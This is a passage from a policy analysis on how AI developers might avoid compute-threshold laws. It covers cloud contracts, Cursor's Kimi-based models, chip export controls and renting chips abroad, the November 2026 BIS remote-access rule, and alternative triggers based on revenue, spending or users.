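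A company the size of Anthropic keeps its machines busy all year, so chip supply is probably a bigger concern for it. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing than it has, and it uses four kinds of chip (Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's). According to UA.News, it built software to spread work across them, which it says lowers costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. Most large buyers would want several suppliers for something so scarce, though a regulator who saw only that Anthropic divides its work among several clouds might find this suspicious.

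Developers are also unlikely to have arranged their 2026 supply in response to the American state laws, because capacity takes so long to get. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would have ordered much of its early-2026 capacity between mid-2024 and early 2025, before California passed SB 53. If a developer changed its suppliers because of that law, the change would mostly affect the machines it uses from late 2026. The European threshold is harder to rule out on timing alone, because the EU had adopted the AI Act by mid-2024.

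Anthropic's latest plans would give it more control over its machines. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, power and day-to-day operation of data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself. Anthropic says it wants this because its current suppliers also compete with it in AI. A company using layers of cloud providers to hide its training would be unlikely to shorten the chain just after California's law took effect. This is only weak evidence, though, because a developer has the same duties in California whether it rents or owns its machines.

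### Contract terms that would suggest avoidance

Cloud companies charge for chips and time, so a contract that capped the operations a customer could use on any one model at just below 10^26 would be hard to explain commercially. A developer would also look suspicious if it moved a half-finished run to a more expensive supplier while its existing machines sat idle.

Timing could also help. A developer that began dividing its training between companies soon after a law passed, and stopped when the law changed, would show a pattern similar to that of S-Line, the Japanese trucking group.

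The published terms of Anthropic's contracts, which set minimum payments, prices and dates, look nothing like this. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either side can end the original SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice, but that clause has an obvious use for SpaceX, which may want the chips for its own models. The public sees just part of each contract, so the lack of suspicious terms is only mildly reassuring.

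### Data, training environments and testing

Developers also buy work that depends more on people than on chips. Contractors such as Scale AI recruit people to write and grade example answers. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Other firms build training environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year. Outside organisations such as METR test models for dangerous capabilities.

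Most of this work adds little or nothing to a model's compute total. Answers written by people add no FLOP, and the European Commission does not count compute used for safety testing. Buying these services therefore does little to keep a model below a compute threshold.

A contractor that generates a model's attempts during reinforcement learning does most of that stage's computation. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, paid the firm Fireworks AI to do this for its Composer 2 model, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The work ran on clusters in the United States and Europe, and the full training job used GPUs (AI chips) in three regions.

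Cursor says it spread the work to allow larger training jobs and to keep them going when one part fails. Some services did fail during the run, and training continued. So a training run can span several places and two companies for ordinary engineering reasons. In Europe, the contractor's share of the compute still counts towards Cursor's total.

### Cursor's models and their Chinese base

Composer 2 is also the best-documented case of a company building on another developer's model. Cursor released it in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After users found out, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into Kimi K2.5 and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI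 coding tasks* (2026).

Robinson referred to a quarter of the compute, which would also include reinforcement learning, but The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes it as a quarter of the "pretraining". In May Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same version of Kimi. *Introducing Composer 2.5* named the base this time. According to The Decoder, Cursor put its own share of the compute at 85%.

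Cursor gave only shares, but the totals can be estimated from Moonshot's published figures. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, then used about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. The 6ND formula gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the first run and 5.9 × 10^24 for both. Cursor didn't specify whether it counted only the first run or both as the base, so the table gives a range.

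| Cursor model | Cursor's description | Estimated total in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | A quarter of the compute came from Kimi | 1.2 to 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% of the compute was Cursor's own | 2.0 to 3.9 × 10^25 |
| A larger model, trained from scratch with SpaceXAI | Ten times more total compute | 2.0 to 3.9 × 10^26 |

Composer 2 closely resembles the invented case B, in which a firm added three times the compute of the open model it started from. The numbers almost match at the low end of the range, where Cursor would have used 9 × 10^24 FLOP itself, just below the European threshold, and Kimi's training would have taken the total above it. Cursor easily meets Europe's one-third test for becoming the provider of a modified model, so the Commission would expect it to count Kimi's training and notify the AI Office. However, Cursor might argue that a coding model isn't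 general-purpose.

Cursor probably didn't build on Kimi to avoid a threshold. Composer 2 was far below the American threshold, and starting from Kimi didn't keep it below the European one. Using an open base model saved Cursor the cost of a first training run. A simpler explanation for its initial silence is that an American company may not want to advertise a Chinese base model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

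Cursor's next move is better evidence. It could have kept improving open models for some time without approaching 10^26 FLOP. But when it announced a training partnership with SpaceX, Cursor said it was "bottlenecked by compute" and that each increase in compute had produced a more capable model. The model it planned with SpaceXAI would be above the American threshold even on the lowest estimate in the table. In June, Cursor put the model's compute at ten to twenty times that of its earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*.

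Cursor went ahead even though it was also likely to face the heavier duties once its revenue for a full calendar year exceeded $500 million. Its reported annualised revenue was more than $2 billion. One company's choice doesn't show how others would behave, but it fits the earlier calculation, in which a developer whose ideal run is well above a threshold gains little by staying below it.

SpaceX and Cursor were training a model together for a few months while still separately owned. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to Verdict. By then SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5, which it said it had trained alongside Cursor (Constellation Research, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*, 2026). This may be the model Cursor had described.

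When companies train a model jointly, SB 53's wording leaves it unclear which of them "has used" the computing. That made little difference here, because SpaceXAI's earlier models Grok 3 and Grok 4 were already above 10^26 FLOP by Epoch's estimates, which CSIS cites, and the purchase means that California adds the two companies' revenue together.

### Apple and Google's Gemini

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that the next generation of Apple's AI models would be based on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. Google trained Gemini, so it keeps the developer's duties for that model. If Apple only runs a finished model, it has no developer's duties in California or New York. If it does a lot of further training, it could count as the provider of a new model under European law.

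The motive again seems commercial. At the assumed price, $1 billion would rent enough computing for about seven runs of 10^26 FLOP, while the published estimate of compliance costs for a model that size is about $1.5 million. Apple was behind its competitors in AI and had delayed an improved version of Siri, and paying Google was a quick way to catch up.

If Apple trained Gemini further using less than 10^26 FLOP of its own, the resulting model might have no frontier developer under California law, even though neither company was trying to avoid it.

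### What governments have asked of cloud providers

Cloud providers are an obvious place to look for a hidden training run because they know who is paying for a large cluster of chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies. The rule would have required them to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks.

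The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office. The reports on training runs were based on Executive Order 14110, which Trump then revoked. The identity checks rest on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still introduce them, but it does not seem to have issued a final rule. The proposal covered foreign customers, so the government would not have learned from it about an American developer that split its training between American clouds.

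California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers as well. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the text. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of the cluster would have had to:

- identify the customer, its business purpose and its source of payment
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
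- record the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, and when
- keep records of these checks for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down the customer's training or models promptly

The bill applied only to clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at the usual rating, or fewer if the higher rating for less precise arithmetic counts. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would have been too small at either rating, yet it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months. The bill also set no period for adding up a customer's use. A customer like Anthropic would have triggered the checks constantly, although it is already publicly known that Anthropic trains large models.

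An operator that broke these rules would have faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. These amounts are very small compared with a contract worth $1.25 billion a month. The bill was tougher on corporate structures. A court would have had to hold all affiliated companies liable if they had arranged themselves "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and this would have prevented the state from recovering penalties.

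European negotiators never considered extending duties to computing providers, according to CSIS, even though some of them wanted strict rules for developers.

### Cloud providers as record-keepers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for involving cloud companies. It proposes that providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They would secure models, keep records, verify what developers report and sometimes enforce the rules. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) summarizes the proposal and explains that providers already collect much of the information they would need, because they use it to run their businesses. They know which machines a customer requested and for how long, and they monitor network traffic and energy use.

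Such records would give regulators a figure that the developer doesn't control, which the French and Pakistani studies suggest is valuable. But a provider that saw only chip-hours could overestimate the compute used. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1. If a provider assumed that every chip ran at its rated peak, it would calculate 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and report a model above the American threshold. The true figure was 3.8 × 10^25. To avoid false alarms like this, a provider would also need to know what fraction of their peak speed the chips reached.

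Privacy is the most serious objection. Providers don't normally inspect a customer's code or data, and customers would object if they started. Heim and colleagues suggested that special hardware features could one day confirm facts about a training run without revealing its contents, but expected them to take two to four years to build into chips. Basic records reveal much less than code or data, but a competitor could still use the length and size of a training run to estimate when a new model will appear. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic and also compete with it, so Anthropic would want strict limits on which of their employees saw such records.

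The cost of verifying customers depends on how many a rule covers. Checking the handful of companies that can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP would be cheap. Verifying every foreign customer, as the Commerce Department proposed, would mean checking huge numbers of small accounts that could never train a frontier model. Checking those accounts may be worth doing to catch hackers, but enforcing a compute threshold doesn't require it.

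Customers could also leave for suppliers in countries without such rules. This is a concern for small purchases, because a developer can find a few hundred chips in many places. It is less of a concern for frontier training while chips are scarce. Few suppliers could offer 100,000 chips at short notice, and moving a valuable model to an unfamiliar company just to avoid an identity check would be a big risk. Customers will be more likely to leave if more countries build large data centres and don't cooperate on records.

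Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting a training run split among several providers is probably feasible if the providers identify their customers and share records of large jobs with each other or with a regulator. Their analysis is theoretical and was not tested on real cloud records, and Fist also worked on the earlier proposal. The record sharing is not yet in place, since neither the EU's AI Act nor the three American state laws require it.

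## Chip export controls and training in foreign data centres

Since October 2022 the United States has used numerical limits on performance to decide which AI chips companies may sell to China. Nvidia designed new chips to fit just under the limits, and Chinese developers rented the restricted chips in other countries. This is the closest example of the AI industry reacting to a numerical limit on computing. But a developer that can't buy the chips it needs has far more reason to get around the rules than one that only has to publish a safety framework.

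### Chips built to fit the limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, set the first limits in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China, which BIS would normally refuse, if it reached two limits at once. One was a speed of 4,800 on a measure that BIS now calls total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

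The other threshold was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes (GB) a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds. It did 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 GB a second.

The controls applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to get under only one. Within about a month it announced the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but had links of 400 GB a second. In 2023 it changed the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

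Slower links hinder training, because thousands of chips must constantly swap results, but they didn't prevent it. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. The training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip performed 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, compared with about 4 × 10^14 for Meta's H100s. This comparison somewhat overstates the H800's relative performance, because DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process faster. DeepSeek's engineers also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic between chips. The restriction therefore slowed DeepSeek's training to some extent and required a good deal of engineering, but DeepSeek still produced a leading model.

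In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links and looked at speed alone. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the main limits as a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips that also meet a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test stops buyers from getting the same power out of many small chips. Sellers had to notify BIS before shipping chips in a lower tier to China. That tier began at a TPP of 2,400 for most large chips, or 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

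The A800 and H800 were now far too fast. Nvidia designed three replacements, and all of them came in just below the lower tier.

| Chip | What Nvidia cut | Chip's figure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Links | 400 GB a second | 600 |
| H800 | Links, and 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses | 400 GB a second | 600 |
| H20 | Speed | TPP of 2,368 | 2,400 |
| L20 | Speed | Density of 3.14 | 3.2 |
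| L2 | Speed | TPP of 1,544 | 1,600 |

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing speed, so a developer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100 in training. However, BIS had not limited memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100. A chip reads a model's parameters from memory for each token it generates, so the H20 suits answering users and generating the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning.

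This bunching is clear without fitting a curve. The three chips of 2023 were each within 4% of a limit, they appeared weeks after BIS published the new rule, and Nvidia said it had designed the A800 to meet the government's test. Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to do so, since its sales to China were about $17 billion in the year to January 2025. Chipmakers are also unusually well placed to aim for a limit, because they can set a chip's speed exactly and sell hundreds of thousands of chips from one design. A developer that keeps training below 10^26 FLOP, by contrast, has to give up capability on each model it trains this way.

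### Renting the chips instead

Until November 2026, the export rules barely addressed renting chips. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the ordinary reading of the rules, a Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could therefore rent them from a data centre in Malaysia.

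Many Chinese companies responded to American chip export controls by training models in foreign data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American chips as the controls tightened, and attributes the rise largely to data centres serving Chinese customers. The import figures overstate the effect because American cloud companies were also building in the region, and Chinese companies need machines there to serve their own customers abroad.

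Reports about individual companies are better evidence. *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, an article on the Polish technology site Telepolis, summarises several. The Wall Street Journal found in 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, in a deal worth around $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer, so the export rules evidently shaped this deal. At the efficiency Meta achieved, those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks. According to other reports, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their Qwen and Doubao models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia.

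Japan was another location. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had secured most of about 15,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese data-centre company.

These are press reports about private contracts, and the companies have mostly kept quiet. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond when Reuters asked about their chip spending in late 2026, according to its article in The Straits Times, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Tencent and Alibaba have told investors more. After the US restricted renting in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that everyone in China would have less advanced computing, regardless of when they had begun "leasing or building capacities outside of China". He expected delays to Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could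 affect its data centres abroad, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. These statements are more convincing than an anonymous source because the executives are admitting to shareholders a dependence they would rather not have.

Estimates of how much computing power China gets through remote access are rougher. CNA cites an October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which projected that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. The institute has argued for tighter chip controls, and the projection predates the new rule.

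### Alleged smuggling

Renting chips in a foreign data centre looked like avoidance, in the terms used earlier, because the chips stay where the exporter sent them. Smuggling is evasion because it means moving chips into China without a licence, which has been illegal throughout.

The largest public investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. International Business Times' *Megaspeed International* cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced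 chips through a Malaysian subsidiary.

The authorities have announced no charges. Megaspeed told AFP that it was looking into its own export practices and welcomed appropriate scrutiny (The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026)).

Both kinds of conduct first appear as a company in Southeast Asia buying far more chips than local customers seem to need, so import statistics can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires an inspector who can count the machines. US officials visited Megaspeed with Singapore's police in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

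### Four years of partial answers

BIS took a year to replace the export limits that the A800 and H800 fell below. Closing the loophole for renting chips in foreign data centres took much longer, partly because two administrations disagreed about how to do it.

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. It also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, which would have given that threshold a second legal use. Chipmakers and allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and for the next eighteen months it was unclear which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

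BIS published guidance in its place that month, warning that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese parties that were meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. BIS also told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. Ten megawatts is enough to power roughly 7,000 H100s.

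Customer checks also became a condition for selling chips directly to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips, such as the H200, an H100 with more memory. Chinese buyers had to show that they had adequate security procedures, including checks on anyone who would use the chips remotely. There may now be few sales on these terms, because Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China by November.

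On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over the renting of chips. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to a controlled chip as well as for shipping one. The Senate had its own version, but the bill had not become law by mid-November 2026 and will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

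A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. It would let cloud companies report customers they suspect of misusing chips. One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, complained that China was "simply renting what they can't buy" (IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). Voluntary reporting would probably add little, because providers would lose business by reporting their best customers.

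### The rule on remote access

BIS then acted without Congress. Its new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from circumventing the chip controls through data centres in third countries.

Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP) in total. Restricted companies are those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or about twenty other countries, including Russia and Iran. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so National Law Review calculates that 758 of them exceed the limit.

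This is a limit on the size of a cluster, whereas AI laws set thresholds for the total computation in a training run. Comparing the two requires assuming a running time. At the efficiency Meta achieved, 757 H100s would perform about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just short of the European threshold. They could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about four months, but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips without a licence to train a decent model, though slowly.

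The rule anticipates most of the ways of dividing or disguising the work described in earlier sections:

- **Several sites.** BIS adds together "linked data centres", which share workloads as one system, even if they are connected only digitally.
- **Subsidiaries and spin-offs.** Data centres must check who owns and controls their customers, so a Chinese company gains nothing by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.
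- **Contractors.** The rule covers customers that train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Paying a foreign firm to do the training doesn't avoid it.
- **Later changes.** An operator that bought its chips for other customers needs permission before switching them to restricted ones, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out.

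The supplier must also ask for the data centre's records of its customer checks. If the data centre can't or won't provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. This is stricter than anything California's SB 1047 would have required of computing operators, because not asking puts the supplier in a worse legal position.

The rule leaves some gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. It exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. It also seems to count by data centre rather than add up what one customer rents from unconnected providers. A Chinese developer might rent 700 H100s from each of five companies and use them for separate experiments. If it combined the five sets for one training run, BIS could argue that they had become linked.

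On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster published an alert suggesting that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary compliance advice, but it shows how quickly a numerical limit starts to influence how companies arrange their machines.

### Whether the renting was ever lawful

BIS claims that some of the earlier renting already broke the law. A rule from October 2023 required a licence to export advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now interprets this to include chips for a data centre where one such company uses more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that breached the 2023 rule to report themselves, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If INF Tech used more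 than half of its Indonesian data centre's computing power, the company that sold the chips might have needed a licence.

The companies seem to have the better argument. BIS had said in published advice since 2009 that renting out computing power wasn't covered, and WilmerHale notes that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new authority. BIS has a stronger case where an operator bought chips specifically for one Chinese customer, because those chips were "for" that customer in a fairly ordinary sense.

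The same doubt about authority applies to the new rule. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone outside BIS (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures if the US enforces the rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

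Even so, Chinese companies reacted within weeks. Reuters reported that Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia chip budget to Chinese suppliers. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi model that Cursor built on, warned that losing overseas computing could increase the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model.

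These companies would like the rule withdrawn, so they have some reason to exaggerate, and a model can be late for many reasons. But Chinese chips are slower and in short supply, so companies wouldn't plan to switch to them if they had an easier way around the rule. Their plans could still change, since operators that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and nobody knows how strictly BIS will enforce the rule.

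### How far the comparison holds

The chip controls show that companies will design products to fit a limit if it is precise and the market is large. In 2022 Nvidia slowed the links between its chips and kept their processing speed, because the links mattered less to its customers. In 2023 BIS limited processing speed, so Nvidia reduced it and added memory. AI developers facing a training-compute threshold could likewise shift computation from training to answering queries.

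BIS controlled chip sales but left renting almost untouched, and Chinese developers moved to renting on a large scale. SB 53's uncertain treatment of contractors leaves a similar gap. BIS eventually needed ownership checks, a rule for linked sites and a duty on suppliers to ask questions, which suggests that closing such a gap takes several measures together.

Compute thresholds shouldn't be expected to prompt evasion on the same scale as export controls, because developers have much less to gain from it. A Chinese developer that couldn't rent chips abroad might have had no way to train a competitive model, so INF Tech's $100 million deal could be worth nearly any markup. But a developer would pay no more to get round a transparency law than the law costs it. If a contractor charged 10% extra to perform a run of 10^26 FLOP in its own name, the markup would be $14 million at the price assumed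 earlier. That is more than nine times the published compliance estimate of $1.5 million for a model that size, so a developer acting only to avoid the duties would do better to comply.

Developers moved their training to Malaysia because export controls depend on where a chip is and who uses it. Moving training abroad does little to help them avoid the transparency duties in Europe and New York, which don't depend on where a model was trained.

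People smuggle chips because buyers in China will pay far above the normal price for them, whereas hiding a training run saves a developer very little. The Megaspeed investigation, whatever its outcome, is therefore a poor guide to how often developers will evade compute thresholds.

BIS's new reading of its 2023 rule is more relevant to developers in California. The companies that rented out chips had seventeen years of official advice supporting them, but BIS still told some of them that they might have broken the law. A developer that splits a training run between two affiliates, relying on its own interpretation of "the person has used", would have no official advice to support it.

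## Revenue, spending, users and capability as triggers

BIS needed several rules working together to control what its limit on chip speed had missed. Legislators who want AI laws to be harder to avoid have mostly looked instead for a different trigger, the fact that brings a law's duties into force. They could use a developer's revenue, research budget or number of users, or what its model can do. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most laws on frontier AI assumed better models would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning when a model answers. But even if a developer can't avoid a new trigger by training less, it may be able to avoid it by booking less revenue, counting fewer users or doing worse on a test.

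### Revenue

California, New York and Illinois already combine compute with a $500 million revenue test for their heavier duties. The test uses the revenue of a company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. Accountants have to prepare this figure anyway, and a developer can't lower it by training differently.

Turning away customers to stay below $500 million in revenue would rarely make sense. If a developer heading for $520 million keeps a fifth of each extra dollar as profit, refusing $20 million of business would lose it $4 million. That is more than twice the published estimate of $1.5 million for complying with the European duties at 10^26 FLOP. With that profit margin and compliance cost, refusing business would save money only for a company heading for less than $507.5 million. An AI company of that size is often growing so fast that it would cross the threshold within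 months.

Changing how the company records its sales is much cheaper. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a model through a cloud company, which keeps 20%. The developer's revenue is $600 million if it counts the customers' full payments, and $480 million if it counts only what the cloud company passes on. SB 53 refers to gross revenue but doesn't settle whether the full payment is the developer's revenue or the cloud company's. Under accounting rules, that generally depends on which company controls the service before the customer receives it, and lawyers can write a contract with that test in mind.

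Revenue triggers also take effect late. A company that launches its first product in February and takes in $2 billion by December stays in California's lighter tier until the new year. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models, has a similar flaw. The AI policy blogger thezvi noted in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill's test is based on a model's past revenue, so any new model starts outside it. He expected legislators to fix this, perhaps by using anticipated revenue or the whole company's revenue.

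A developer with no product could stay outside a revenue test for years. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would be a frontier developer under California's SB 53 but would not have to publish a safety framework. A carmaker that trained such a model would have to publish a framework, because the law counts all revenue, not only revenue from AI. That seems less of a problem, since the carmaker could easily afford to comply.

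### Regulating companies by what they spend

Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a more thorough change in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argued that legislators should regulate the companies that do frontier research instead of individual models, because much of the risk comes from how a company behaves, including how well it protects its model weights and how it uses unreleased models internally. They suggested annual spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger, with $1 billion as an illustrative figure.

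Under a rule based on research spending, a developer with a $3 billion research budget can't avoid coverage by stopping a run at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, distilling a larger model or using more compute to generate answers. Nobody has to decide where one model ends and the next begins. A company also sets its budget in advance, so it knows early whether the law will cover it.

The main weakness is that a developer could record its research engineers and chips as product development or customer support. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they tried to define which uses of compute improve AI capabilities so that a law or voluntary agreement could restrict them. They wanted a definition that would still work if companies changed or redescribed their activities to escape it. The simplest definition counts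 everything an AI company does. They rejected it because companies would then have no reason to put their remaining compute into safety research, but they still preferred counting too much to counting too little.

A spending test could follow that preference by counting all AI spending unless the company shows that some of it had another purpose. It would catch some big firms that spend heavily on ordinary AI products, and it would still miss developers that spend little. At $2 an hour, the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek's total research budget was certainly larger, but a company could plausibly produce a strong model for well under $1 billion a year.

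The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the summer of 2026, partly follows this approach. According to thezvi, who had not yet read the whole bill, its full licensing scheme applies only above very large thresholds for revenue and AI spending. A licence could cost a company far more than a transparency report, so companies near those thresholds would probably try much harder to keep their reported figures below them than SB 53 has given them reason to. The bill would give enforcement to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and permanently bar the states from stepping in, so nobody else could act if that official didn't check the accounts.

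### Anthropic's proposal for 10^25

Anthropic wants a federal law that combines a test of company size with a much lower compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Under the framework it published in June, a developer of very large models would have to follow the rules if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). By October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A spokesperson said the draft reflected the June framework.

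With the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a large developer would gain almost nothing by training less. At the price assumed earlier, a run of that size costs about $14 million, or 1.4% of a $1 billion research budget, so a company with that budget could hardly do serious frontier work without crossing the threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs 14% of the budget, and a company might well keep most of its models below that threshold, as McCandlish said Anthropic had. A company trying to avoid the law under the 10^25 threshold would therefore change how it accounts for its spending instead of how much it trains.

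David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected to the number. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, he argued that 10^25 is about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models, and that well-funded companies can absorb the costs of safety rules more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

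The size test resolves most of this problem. A start-up that spends $14 million on a training run and earns $50 million a year would have no duties under the bill, provided the final version keeps the test.

Sacks has a point in writing "eventually", because fixed dollar amounts catch more companies as the industry grows. Cursor was a small start-up a few years ago, and by 2026 it had models above 10^25 FLOP and reported annualised revenue of more than $2 billion. It would probably be covered, though it may no longer count as a start-up at that size. Other companies that build products on open models could follow. Legislators could limit how many more companies are covered by raising the dollar amounts in line with total spending on AI.

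Anthropic said in October that it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the revision may not change the compute threshold, because the backlash came from safety advocates who thought the bill would make it harder to stop a dangerous model.

### Counting users

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes its strictest duties, including yearly risk assessments and independent audits, on online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each company counts its own users and must publish the average at least every six months. The European Commission then designates the services above the threshold, and the duties begin four months later.

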